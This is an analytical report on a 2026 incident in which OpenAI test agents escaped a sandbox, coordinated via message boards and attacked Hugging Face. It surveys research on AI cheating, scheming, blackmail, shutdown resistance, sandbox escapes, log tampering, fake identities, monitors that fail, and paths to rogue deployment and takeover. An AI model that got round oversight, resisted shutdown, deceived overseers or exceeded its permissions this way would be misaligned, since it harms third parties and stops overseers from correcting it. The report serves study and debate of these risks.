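AISI counts any out-of-scope action as cheating, even if the model misunderstood the rules. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. But in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a clearer example from Anthropic. Claude Mythos came across test answers on a misconfigured machine, and a tool for reading its internal activity showed the model thinking about how to cover its tracks.

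Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training matters a good deal. If so, developers may be able to reduce cheating without making their models less capable.

AISI's models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote about their plans at length. OpenAI may have been lucky that they did. A monitor that reads chains of thought could have caught the July attack but might miss a similar one by a model that writes less about its plans.

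### Scheming, blackmail and shutdown

The best-known scheming tests are those Apollo Research ran on o1 before its release in December 2024. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal strongly, then let it discover while working that its developer or user wanted something else. The model could adopt their goal, openly continue with its own, or pretend to cooperate. Apollo built the scenarios so that pretending was the best way to achieve the assigned goal.

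According to OpenAI, o1 tried to disable what it took to be a monitoring system in 5% of cases. In 2%, it tried to overwrite a planned replacement's weights with its own. In a data-processing task, it secretly altered the data to suit its own goal 19% of the time. When Apollo questioned it about such actions, it denied them or made up an explanation in 99% of cases. In 37% of another set of scenarios, it followed the developer's goal when it thought it was being tested and its own goal when it thought it was deployed with little oversight.

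The July agents falsified records too, but they were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set, and nobody had given them a goal that conflicted with OpenAI's. No one questioned them while they were running, so the incident can't show whether they would have lied as readily as o1 did.

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment produced the most widely reported result. As Thorstad (2026) summarises it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails that let it work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but the emails gave it a motive, a deadline and a means of pressure, so the result is little evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

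Palisade Research tested shutdown more directly by giving thirteen models a series of maths problems and warning them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. It counted a model as resisting if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence that people could not shut down a dangerous AI system. No serious harm was at stake, the tests used only one kind of task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. The models were also told to finish their problems and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt their work.

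A follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind supports the view that the models were mainly trying to finish the task. When the researchers explained to three models how to let the shutdown happen, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. If the models had been trying to survive, this news should have made them resist more.

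On this reading, the shutdown results are closer to the July attack than they first appear, because in both cases agents did something improper to complete an assigned task. A drive to survive doesn't explain either case well, and some of the ExploitGym agents knowingly risked ending their own runs.

Soon after the attack became public, Astral Codex Ten asked whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers, and whether they would have resisted being turned off. METR later found that one agent had vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a dataset. This is mildly reassuring, but it is one case, and the agents had easier ways to get the answers. It is still unknown whether they would have resisted being turned off.

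### Are the tests too artificial?

The usual objection to these experiments is that researchers build the misbehaviour into the scenario. OpenAI warned that Apollo's scenarios were "not necessarily representative of most typical deployment scenarios". Critics also say that small changes in wording can produce or remove the result, and the experiments' own figures support this.

| Behaviour and model | What changed | Rate before | Rate after |
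|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly altering data, o1 | No instruction to pursue its goal strongly | 19% | 6% |
| Cheating on impossible puzzles, GPT-5 | Told to stop and report faulty tests | 92% | 1% |
| Cheating on impossible puzzles, o3 | Told to stop and report faulty tests | over 85% | 33% |
| Cheating in impossible software projects, GPT-5 | Could hand the task to a person | 54% | 9% |
| Resisting shutdown, o3 | Told to allow it | 88–95% | 2% |
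| Resisting shutdown, Grok 4 | Told to allow it | 88–95% | 72% |

A behaviour that disappears after one added sentence is unlikely to come from a strong, fixed goal. But this objection is weaker for cheating than for scheming. In their loosest prompt, Zhong and colleagues told models to pass all the tests, so cheating could count as obedience. When they removed that demand, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. Cheating fell sharply only when they told models what to do about a faulty test.

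The ExploitGym agents also had a prohibition but no good way to stop. The results for GPT-5 suggest that an official way to report a broken task might have prevented much of the trouble. It might not work for every model, because the option to hand the task to a person had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Critics also argue that a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well because it expects people to be watching, or unusually badly because it thinks nothing is real. The July agents knew that they were taking ExploitGym, but those that recognised Hugging Face as out of bounds were not treating it as part of the test. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions two other incidents in which a model realised that its target was probably real. The older model carried on, while the newer one stopped.

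The July attack answers part of the objection. Critics can no longer reasonably say that agents break rules only in scenarios that researchers have built to make them do it. Nobody designed the test to provoke misbehaviour, invented a conflict between the agents and OpenAI, or told the agents to succeed at any cost. The companies they attacked, the passwords and the private data were all real.

But the agents were still taking a hacking test. Astral Codex Ten lists this as the first mitigating factor, because such a test "naturally suggests the idea of hacking", and the missing safeguards as the second. An agent asked to fix a bug or plan a trip would have less reason to think of breaking into anything, though the agent with the spreadsheet task in May still tried to get around its limits.

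Unlike a good experiment, the incident also lacks a controlled comparison. The test included many solvable tasks, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible ones. But agents with solvable tasks could also finish early, and OpenAI had switched the filters off for the whole test, so it is hard to say how much each condition contributed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) adds such a comparison to reported incidents by rebuilding each one on isolated computers in two versions that differ only in the suspected cause. In one example, a coding agent had deleted a company's live database, reportedly because its test programs used the same database as the live site. Current models wiped the data in about half of the runs that reproduced this arrangement, and in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database.

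Wang and colleagues made 108 such reconstructions of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause, and in at most 1% of runs without it. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 2% of runs when they added a warning that named the danger and its consequence. With a note of the same length that did not mention the danger, the five models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs.

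These results partly answer the objection that the test scenarios are contrived. Ordinary features of real systems, such as a shared database or a broken task, can steer models as prompts do, and developers often don't notice these features until something goes wrong. However, the warning worked because the researchers already knew what the danger was. In most of these cases, the models had also missed a danger while following instructions, whereas many of the July agents had recognised that they were out of bounds.

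### What should readers have expected in July 2026?

By early July, this research had given good reason to expect some kinds of misbehaviour but little reason to expect others.

| Experiments | Reasonable expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The o1-preview episode and impossible tasks | Many agents with impossible tasks will cheat, and some will misuse the systems around the test | They did, and then attacked other companies |
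| Apollo's scheming tests | A few agents will tamper with oversight or records, mostly if they have a conflicting goal | Agents falsified records, but to pass the assigned test |
| Anthropic's blackmail test | Agents facing replacement may use private information against people | The agents did not face replacement, and there is no report of blackmail |
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Agents may get around a shutdown that interrupts their task, unless told clearly to allow it | No report of resistance, but nobody tried to stop them during the attack |

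AISI's results would have strengthened the first expectation, but they were not published until July 21, after the attack was over. At GPT-5.4's rate of 14.1%, about 1,400 of 10,000 agents would try to cheat. The models in the attack may have had quite different rates, but OpenAI should have planned for large numbers of cheating agents.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* goes further and argues that the attack should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation" for anyone who had read the literature on AI risk. That is right about the cheating and the attempts to leave the test environment, but less convincing about the rest. All the experiments in the table tested agents one at a time, and none would have led a reader to expect 1,200 agents to build a message board, divide up the work and risk their own results for one another.

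The incident should therefore change readers' views most about cooperation and scale. It gives little reason to think blackmail or self-preservation is more likely than it was in June. It also doesn't make the laboratory results on those behaviours less credible, because the agents never faced the situations that produced those results.

### Rebuilding the incident in the laboratory

Two months after the attack, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* whether better tests would have predicted it. They divided the incident into four steps and built a simplified environment for each. In the first, an agent tries to misuse a package server because its task needs the internet. In the second, it asks other agents for help. In the third, it shares a way of breaking in, and in the fourth, it uses one to reach an outside company. They ran each model 64 times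 per step, and most of the models were publicly available. They could test GPT-5.6 Sol only on the first two steps because its filters blocked the others.

Some steps were easy to reproduce. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the attack, tried to misuse the package server in all 64 runs of the first step. It expressed doubts about hacking in only two runs and went ahead both times, but in 47 runs it expressed concern that making up the missing data would be deceptive. It seems to have learned in training that fabrication is wrong, but not that breaking into a server is. Similarly, the July agents vetoed a polite email in the middle of a hacking campaign. In the fourth step, agents very often hacked beyond the limits of their task, and some tried attacks that the researchers had not meant to make possible.

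Asking for help was much rarer, but it became far more common when Slocum and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the model it had been trained to work well with other agents. This supports the view that teamwork training contributed to the July message board, although a line in a prompt is only a rough substitute for training. Models also differed in how often they reasoned about other agents. In the third step, GLM-5.2 did so in 2% of runs and its successor, GLM-5.3, in 92%.

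The second step also produced an unplanned version of the July incident. Some agents found a flaw in the commercial sandbox service the researchers were using, downloaded the test's source code and read how it would score them. They concluded that asking other agents for help would raise their score, so they asked, although this was the misbehaviour the researchers wanted to measure. Slocum and colleagues had to exclude those runs.

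The reconstruction also has weaknesses. The environments offered few options, which may have pushed agents towards the improper ones. Programs stood in for the other agents, and the researchers had to guess what notes those agents would have left. Many models also suspected they were being tested, and GLM-5.3 occasionally warned other agents that their surroundings looked simulated. The researchers set up the starting conditions for each step, so the results don't show how often a single group of agents would go through all four steps.

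Slocum and colleagues think standard alignment tests missed the danger because they check a single agent's run for one known kind of misbehaviour. In July, several kinds built on one another across thousands of runs, and some of them would not have looked very serious alone. A small test can also miss rare behaviour, and it took only one agent to start the main message board in July. If one agent in 1,000 would start such a board, a test with 64 runs would have only a 6% chance of catching one, but a group of 10,000 agents would almost certainly include several.

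More runs cost more money, so Slocum and colleagues also had an AI model invent test scenarios from a short description of each behaviour. The model's scenarios produced all four behaviours, with most of the cost going on getting agents to ask for help. Letting the model learn from earlier attempts cut the computing power needed for that step by a factor of 2.2. A developer could use this method to look for rare behaviour before launching thousands of agents. But someone still has to describe the behaviour first, and before July few people would have thought to test whether agents leave each other notes on a package server.

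## Was the incident an isolated case?

Other developers' agents also attacked real companies and people in 2026. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both described such cases since July, and at least one happened months before the attack on Hugging Face. None involved nearly as many agents as that attack.

### METR's collection

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Some agents broke out of test environments and some faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had gathered all 44 cases by June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

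METR used an AI agent to find 24 of the cases in public documents, and believes that most of these happened in real use. Another 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, and AI companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as the scheming and blackmail tests.

Each case has one grade for overreach, meaning how far beyond its task the agent knowingly went, and another for deception. The grades depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. OpenAI was not running that kind of monitoring on its ExploitGym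 agents in July.

The collection shows that such behaviour was well documented before July, but not how common it was. METR does not say how many runs the cases came from, and it did not pick them at random. Its own tests had produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it included the 18 attempts that looked most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from one OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so these counts don't show whether its agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's. METR also could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed.

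### The AI Security Institute's agents

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test machines through an anonymity network. Agents taking a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations since July 25. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

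The agents were supposed to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

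According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to. The case makes the email veto during the attack on Hugging Face much weaker evidence that agents will leave people alone.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

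### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on September 9. In all four, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

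Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it identified the company as real but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

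In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. By September it had revised that view, and it now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, it stopped only if they gave it unambiguous proof that the internet was real. The internal model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

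These agents still had a better excuse than OpenAI's. Someone had wrongly told them that nothing they could reach was real, whereas some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that doing so was outside their task. Anthropic also found no sign that its agents had worked together or tried to evade oversight.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases that the company judged much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal effects. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around payment or token requirements for data, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

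Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a made-up tip through a police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

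| Case | Boundary crossed | What the agent was trying to do | Who noticed, and when | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | A sandbox closed to the internet, then another company's systems | Pass a hacking test | Hugging Face, within three days of the break-in; OpenAI, eleven and a half days after the escape | Private data and credentials taken, machines rebuilt |
| AISI's test | The limits of the task; internet open on purpose | Find data in a simulated network | AISI, within about three days | None found |
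| Claude Opus 4.7 | The limits of the task; internet open by mistake | Retrieve a flag | Anthropic, in its July review | Credentials and several hundred database rows exposed, some records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Retrieve a flag | Anthropic, in its July review | Malicious code on 15 systems, one security company breached |
| Anthropic's research model | The same | Retrieve a flag | Anthropic, in its July review | One company's application breached |
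| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Retrieve a flag | Anthropic, about seven months later | Outside systems breached |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None set out in its instructions | Carry out an example task on a web page | Anthropic, about two months later | A false tip, marked as spam |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected and stopped an agent's break-in by itself. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three incidents, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. AISI had no live monitoring of the test, so it found its case through general security monitoring. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and the delays in the table support that view.

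Better monitors may not solve the whole problem. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, on the break-ins by its models, and they missed the one by Mythos 5. The model had written that it was in a simulation so often that the monitors treated the claim as true.

### How often does it happen?

METR reported tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attackers were 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and 1.4% if it launched 50,000. Though a small share of the total, they were enough to overwhelm a company's defences for a weekend.

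The other cases give very different rates. In AISI's test, agents went out of bounds in 8% of runs overall, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one run in 35) and 21% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also counts nine such runs in 43 for Mythos 5. With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500.

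AISI's overall rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, mostly because the two organisations measured different things. AISI counted any action against outsiders in a single test where every agent had internet access. Anthropic counted only break-ins and divided them by all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, including runs on ordinary tasks. Neither figure is a base rate for AI agents in general. Even at the lower rate, there would be about 43 break-ins in a million similar runs, and developers run tests on that scale.

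These percentages also treat each run as a separate event, but some runs influenced others. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined an attack that others had started, so counting the July attack as one event is just as reasonable as counting it as 700.

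Several searches found nothing comparable. After the fourth break-in came to light, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from all kinds of work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in recent internal tests no model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems, although models did use some misconfigurations. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Serious attacks on outsiders therefore seem very rare across all agent activity, but much less rare in hacking tests that have gone wrong.

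### Is it becoming more common?

Reports of such incidents have multiplied since July. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios story quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. A reporter, citing unnamed sources in a post collected by Flatnine, wrote that OpenAI had found other agents that broke out of their sandboxes. The companies have described few of these episodes publicly, and many may be trivial.

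Disclosure dates don't reliably show when agents misbehaved. The January break-in became public in September, after the AISI case had been disclosed, even though the AISI case happened six months later than the break-in. Anthropic started looking for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and its first search missed the January case because it left out a set of transcripts from agents that also turned out to have had internet access. Much of the apparent surge in incidents since July therefore comes from companies searching old records.

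Disclosure is also largely voluntary. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches, and each company decides what is serious enough to report. Anthropic disclosed a false tip that ended up in a spam folder, but another developer might not have thought it worth mentioning. Most of the known victims of Anthropic's break-ins had noticed nothing, so outsiders can't be relied on to report what companies miss or leave out.

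Counts based on users' reports don't depend on the companies' choices, but news coverage can bias them. AInauten's *Immer mehr Vorfälle, in denen AI der Kontrolle entgleitet* reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks posts on X, recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. But the attack on Hugging Face was in the news in July, so people may have been more willing to post about their own agents.

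An earlier study searched more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 incidents that looked like scheming. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing attention alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but growing use might. If people were running about five times as many agents by the end of the period, the number of incidents per agent would have stayed about the same.

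To measure a trend, researchers would need to know how many agents were running, under what conditions, and how thoroughly they were checked. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

### OpenAI's "rare and unexpected confluence of events"

The events OpenAI refers to are impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, all of which had already appeared in its own training in May.

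Broken tasks are common in the other cases. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe there was no solution within the rules, and two of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets. OpenAI writes that, at the scale of its training, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. But a task doesn't have to be impossible for an agent to go out of bounds. Some of AISI's agents did so even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly, and nothing prevented Haiku 4.5 from choosing a harmless example task.

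Persistence is not unusual either, because developers train for it. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Messages between agents are the least common of the three. Anthropic's agents each worked alone and still broke into real companies, so an attack doesn't require a message board. But AISI's agents shared accounts and instructions in a test of only 122 runs. The July attack is still unique in the number of agents that cooperated and in the new software flaws they exploited to get out of a closed environment. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization", and the other disclosures don't contradict that.

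How often the combination occurs also depends on the number of runs. Suppose that one run in ten has an impossible task, one in ten has the budget to continue for days, and one in ten finds another agent's messages. If these were independent, all three would coincide in one run in 1,000, or about 20 times in a test with 20,000 agents. In practice they are not independent, because agents that are stuck and have time left are more likely to find the messages.

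## What did commentators conclude, and where do they disagree?

Most commentators now accept the main facts of the attack, but they disagree about what kind of problem it was. Three days after OpenAI and METR published their reports, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. Some sceptics think journalists turned a badly run test into science fiction. Most sceptics wrote in July, before METR's investigators had read the agents' reasoning, so their judgements rest partly on different facts.

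### A warning shot for AI takeover

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the few outsiders who have worked with the transcripts, drew one of the most alarming conclusions. Her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal views, describes what she got wrong beforehand. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or a group of helpers started by a single agent. She thought press reports of "notes" might be a garbled reference to the summaries a model writes for itself during a long task. The investigators instead found the main message board, its less popular predecessor, two more boards on the package server and at least two meeting places on the open internet. She had also assumed the agents wanted answer keys, and she had not expected them to take risks for one another or to try so hard to alter their logs.

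Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her judgement of how far agents have moved from ordinary cheating towards the behaviour a takeover would need, not a probability of takeover. She bases it on their numbers, cooperation and deceptiveness, and on the ambition of their improper goals. There is no unit for measuring that distance, so the figure mostly conveys how alarmed she is. Her one dated forecast is easier to check. She thinks that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company.

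Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ajeya Cotra*, that a year earlier, agents typically spent minutes on a cheat. The most ambitious cases in METR's Frontier Risk Report took hours. In one, a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then tried to hack into METR to restart it. The July agents kept their projects going for five days, and some of them might have needed weeks to complete.

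She thinks such agents would have a practical reason to start a rogue deployment. They worried constantly about their remaining budgets and had to recruit volunteers for risky experiments. Extra agents that no person had launched or was monitoring could do the same research much more freely. This group might then enlist newer models, tamper with their training data and weaken the monitoring that could expose it. If the company meanwhile handed more of its research to AI, the group could come to control the development of future models. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those models, which would give the agents a way to seize power.

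Cotra fears that no clearer warning will come before it is too late. The July agents attacked an outside company, which noticed them, and they wrote out their plans in English. Future agents may stay inside their developer's systems and reason in a form that people cannot read. The July agents paid little attention to human observers, probably because the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect an automated check. She thinks that if they had read that people would check their transcripts, as METR's staff do in its own tests, they would have worked just as hard at fooling people, perhaps by reading staff messages to see whether anyone was suspicious.

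This argument is weakest where it moves from cheating to lasting control. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and a group that existed to help them would have no obvious purpose once the test was over. Cotra answers that the group could evolve towards keeping itself going and recruiting smarter models, which is possible, but the transcripts don't show it happening. Her claim about fooling people is a reasonable guess that nobody has tested. The agents also set off an alarm inside OpenAI on July 19, so a rogue deployment there might not have stayed hidden.

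Patel used to doubt such scenarios because a single honest agent could expose a conspiracy. The incident changed his mind because about 1,200 agents used the message board and METR found none that told a person. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Patel as also arguing that agents could have set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI after July 12 without contradicting any public evidence, though he doubts that they did. There is little public evidence about those days, so it rules out very little.

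Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the main lesson was about cooperation, according to Platformer. Clark worries that AI systems are better and much faster at coordinating than people. It is hard to dispute that they are faster, but less clear that they are better, because the agents overwrote one another's work and hundreds of them acted on the same mistake about the scorer.

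### Greenblatt on oversight

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, is more concerned about whether people can still find out what agents have done. In a post on X, Greenblatt wrote that nobody has a good way to understand or oversee AI "swarms". The agents used to analyze the transcripts were about as capable as the attackers, but they were often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow, and each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. The investigators did not learn about the projects' overall structure or the coordinating agent with the large budget until their third visit.

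Semafor highlighted an example of these analyses going wrong. One analysis agent played down an attacker's malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and a second then suggested that the first had been too harsh. The second agent reasoned in part that the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

Greenblatt expects the next investigation to be harder. The July agents reasoned in ordinary language, were fewer than he expects in future, and were not much more capable than people in general. The investigators also had no strong reason to think the analysis agents would sabotage their work. He thinks agents' ability to pursue large, improper projects is growing faster than the help AI gives investigators. He is judging from one investigation, but he was in a better position to judge than almost anyone.

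Greenblatt made a broader argument in an interview with Patel during the investigation, when he could not discuss the incident. He argued that companies train models not to cheat in ways that people detect, while continuing to reward cheating that nobody notices. Over several generations of models, he said, cheating becomes rarer but more serious, and models learn to hide it for longer. Agents in charge of AI research might eventually find it easier to take over the company and fake its results than to do the work. Greenblatt thinks events since early 2025 roughly match the first part of this argument, although he had not expected GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave more than GPT-5.5.

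Patel objected that punishment might teach models to behave, as it does with most children. He noted that Anthropic's audits had found less misbehaviour even as the company used more reinforcement learning, and asked how anyone could refute a theory in which better results mean greater danger. Greenblatt replied that better results are real evidence of improvement, but that models often recognise the audits and behave worst on tasks at the limit of their abilities. The July attack fits his point about hard tasks well, but it is weaker evidence that models hide misbehaviour, because the agents openly described their cheating in their chains of thought.

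### OpenAI's reading: keep safeguards ahead

OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot, but draws a less drastic conclusion. In its view, capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions when safeguards are inadequate. It therefore recommends keeping safeguards ahead of capabilities, and slowing development when safeguards fall behind.

OpenAI is rebuilding its research systems so that one break-in does not give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. It also uses its own models to test these barriers. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever its newer Astra models use tools at all. New training tasks present a model with temptations, such as exposed passwords and persuasive fellow agents, and teach it to stay within its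 permissions. OpenAI eventually wants its systems to shut down severe cases automatically.

These measures address documented failures. Beth Barnes of METR, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, also credited OpenAI for two choices that had made it look worse. It tested models that rarely refuse to hack, which is the best way to find out what they can do, and it did not train its models to keep bad intentions out of their chains of thought.

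Critics doubt that this is enough. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that better infrastructure and safeguards will not stop the problem getting worse as models improve. He wrote that developers have to fix the training that produces the behaviour, and that they do not know how to do so.

Cotra described one way it could fail to fix cheating if developers simply delete the cheats they detect before training. Suppose that 1,000 attempts at a training task succeed, and that 100 of them involve cheating. If a monitor catches 80 of the cheats and the developer deletes those attempts, the remaining 920 still include 20 cheats that the monitor missed. Training rewards these just like the honest attempts. The model may cheat less often afterwards, but the only cheats it has learned from are ones the monitor missed.

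Cotra would rather remove or repair the tasks that reward cheating and, if necessary, return to a version of the model from before the problem began. OpenAI's plan to reward models for recognising broken tasks is a partial step towards this. She does not think her own proposals would be enough either.

Commentators also disagree about whether OpenAI is unusual. Fiora Starlight, another writer quoted by Astral Codex Ten, blamed a company culture that keeps adding training pressure without enough regard for the resulting model's character, and thought Anthropic did better. From July 30 onwards, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, which weakened that contrast. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said no company has a robust solution and that Anthropic should act as if the attack "had happened to us".

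### A security failure

Others think that ordinary security failures explain most of what happened. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has worked on nuclear plant systems and audited dozens of technology companies, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear operators often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, whereas OpenAI relied on a software boundary with a package service running through it. If that is the main problem, engineers can fix it without a theory of what AI wants.

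Forrester, a technology advisory firm, made a similar case in July. It argued that OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and pushed them to overcome obstacles, then relied on one obstacle, the sandbox, to hold. Forrester recommends running such tests like offensive hacking operations, with a named person in charge, agreed conditions for stopping and a plan for notifying outsiders. It also recommends treating benchmark design as a security control, because a test that rewards success regardless of method encourages agents to cross boundaries.

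Forrester promotes its own security framework in the same article, but the record supports much of its advice. An agreed stopping rule might have ended the run on June 27, when OpenAI's staff understood the alert and let the agents continue. Recorded Future accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove the behavioural safeguards, but argues it should then have relied more on other controls.

Willison (2026) highlights Martin Alderson's point that Hugging Face has an "enormous attack surface" because its business involves running untrusted models and code. The break-in is therefore weaker evidence about how agents would perform against a bank or a power company, which has less reason to run files from strangers.

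Researchers who think security will not be enough can point to other escapes. Booth reports that the day before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack, it disclosed that it had shut down a different internal model that had escaped its sandbox. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when a researcher received an email from the model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, told Booth that people should prepare for a world where even best practice is not good enough.

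Repeated escapes could also mean that AI companies build poor sandboxes, so these cases don't settle the argument. The July record is more informative, because the repaired package server failed within days but OpenAI's network controls held. Physically disconnecting the test would probably have prevented the attack. That wouldn't work for agents that customers buy to work on the internet, so developers also have to change how agents behave when they have internet access.

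### The sceptics

Some sceptics reject the language of loss of control altogether. ndurner agrees with Khlaaf, who called the coverage abysmal, and compares it to science fiction. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, questioned the alarm in the first reports and described the breach as the result of a test "that went awry".

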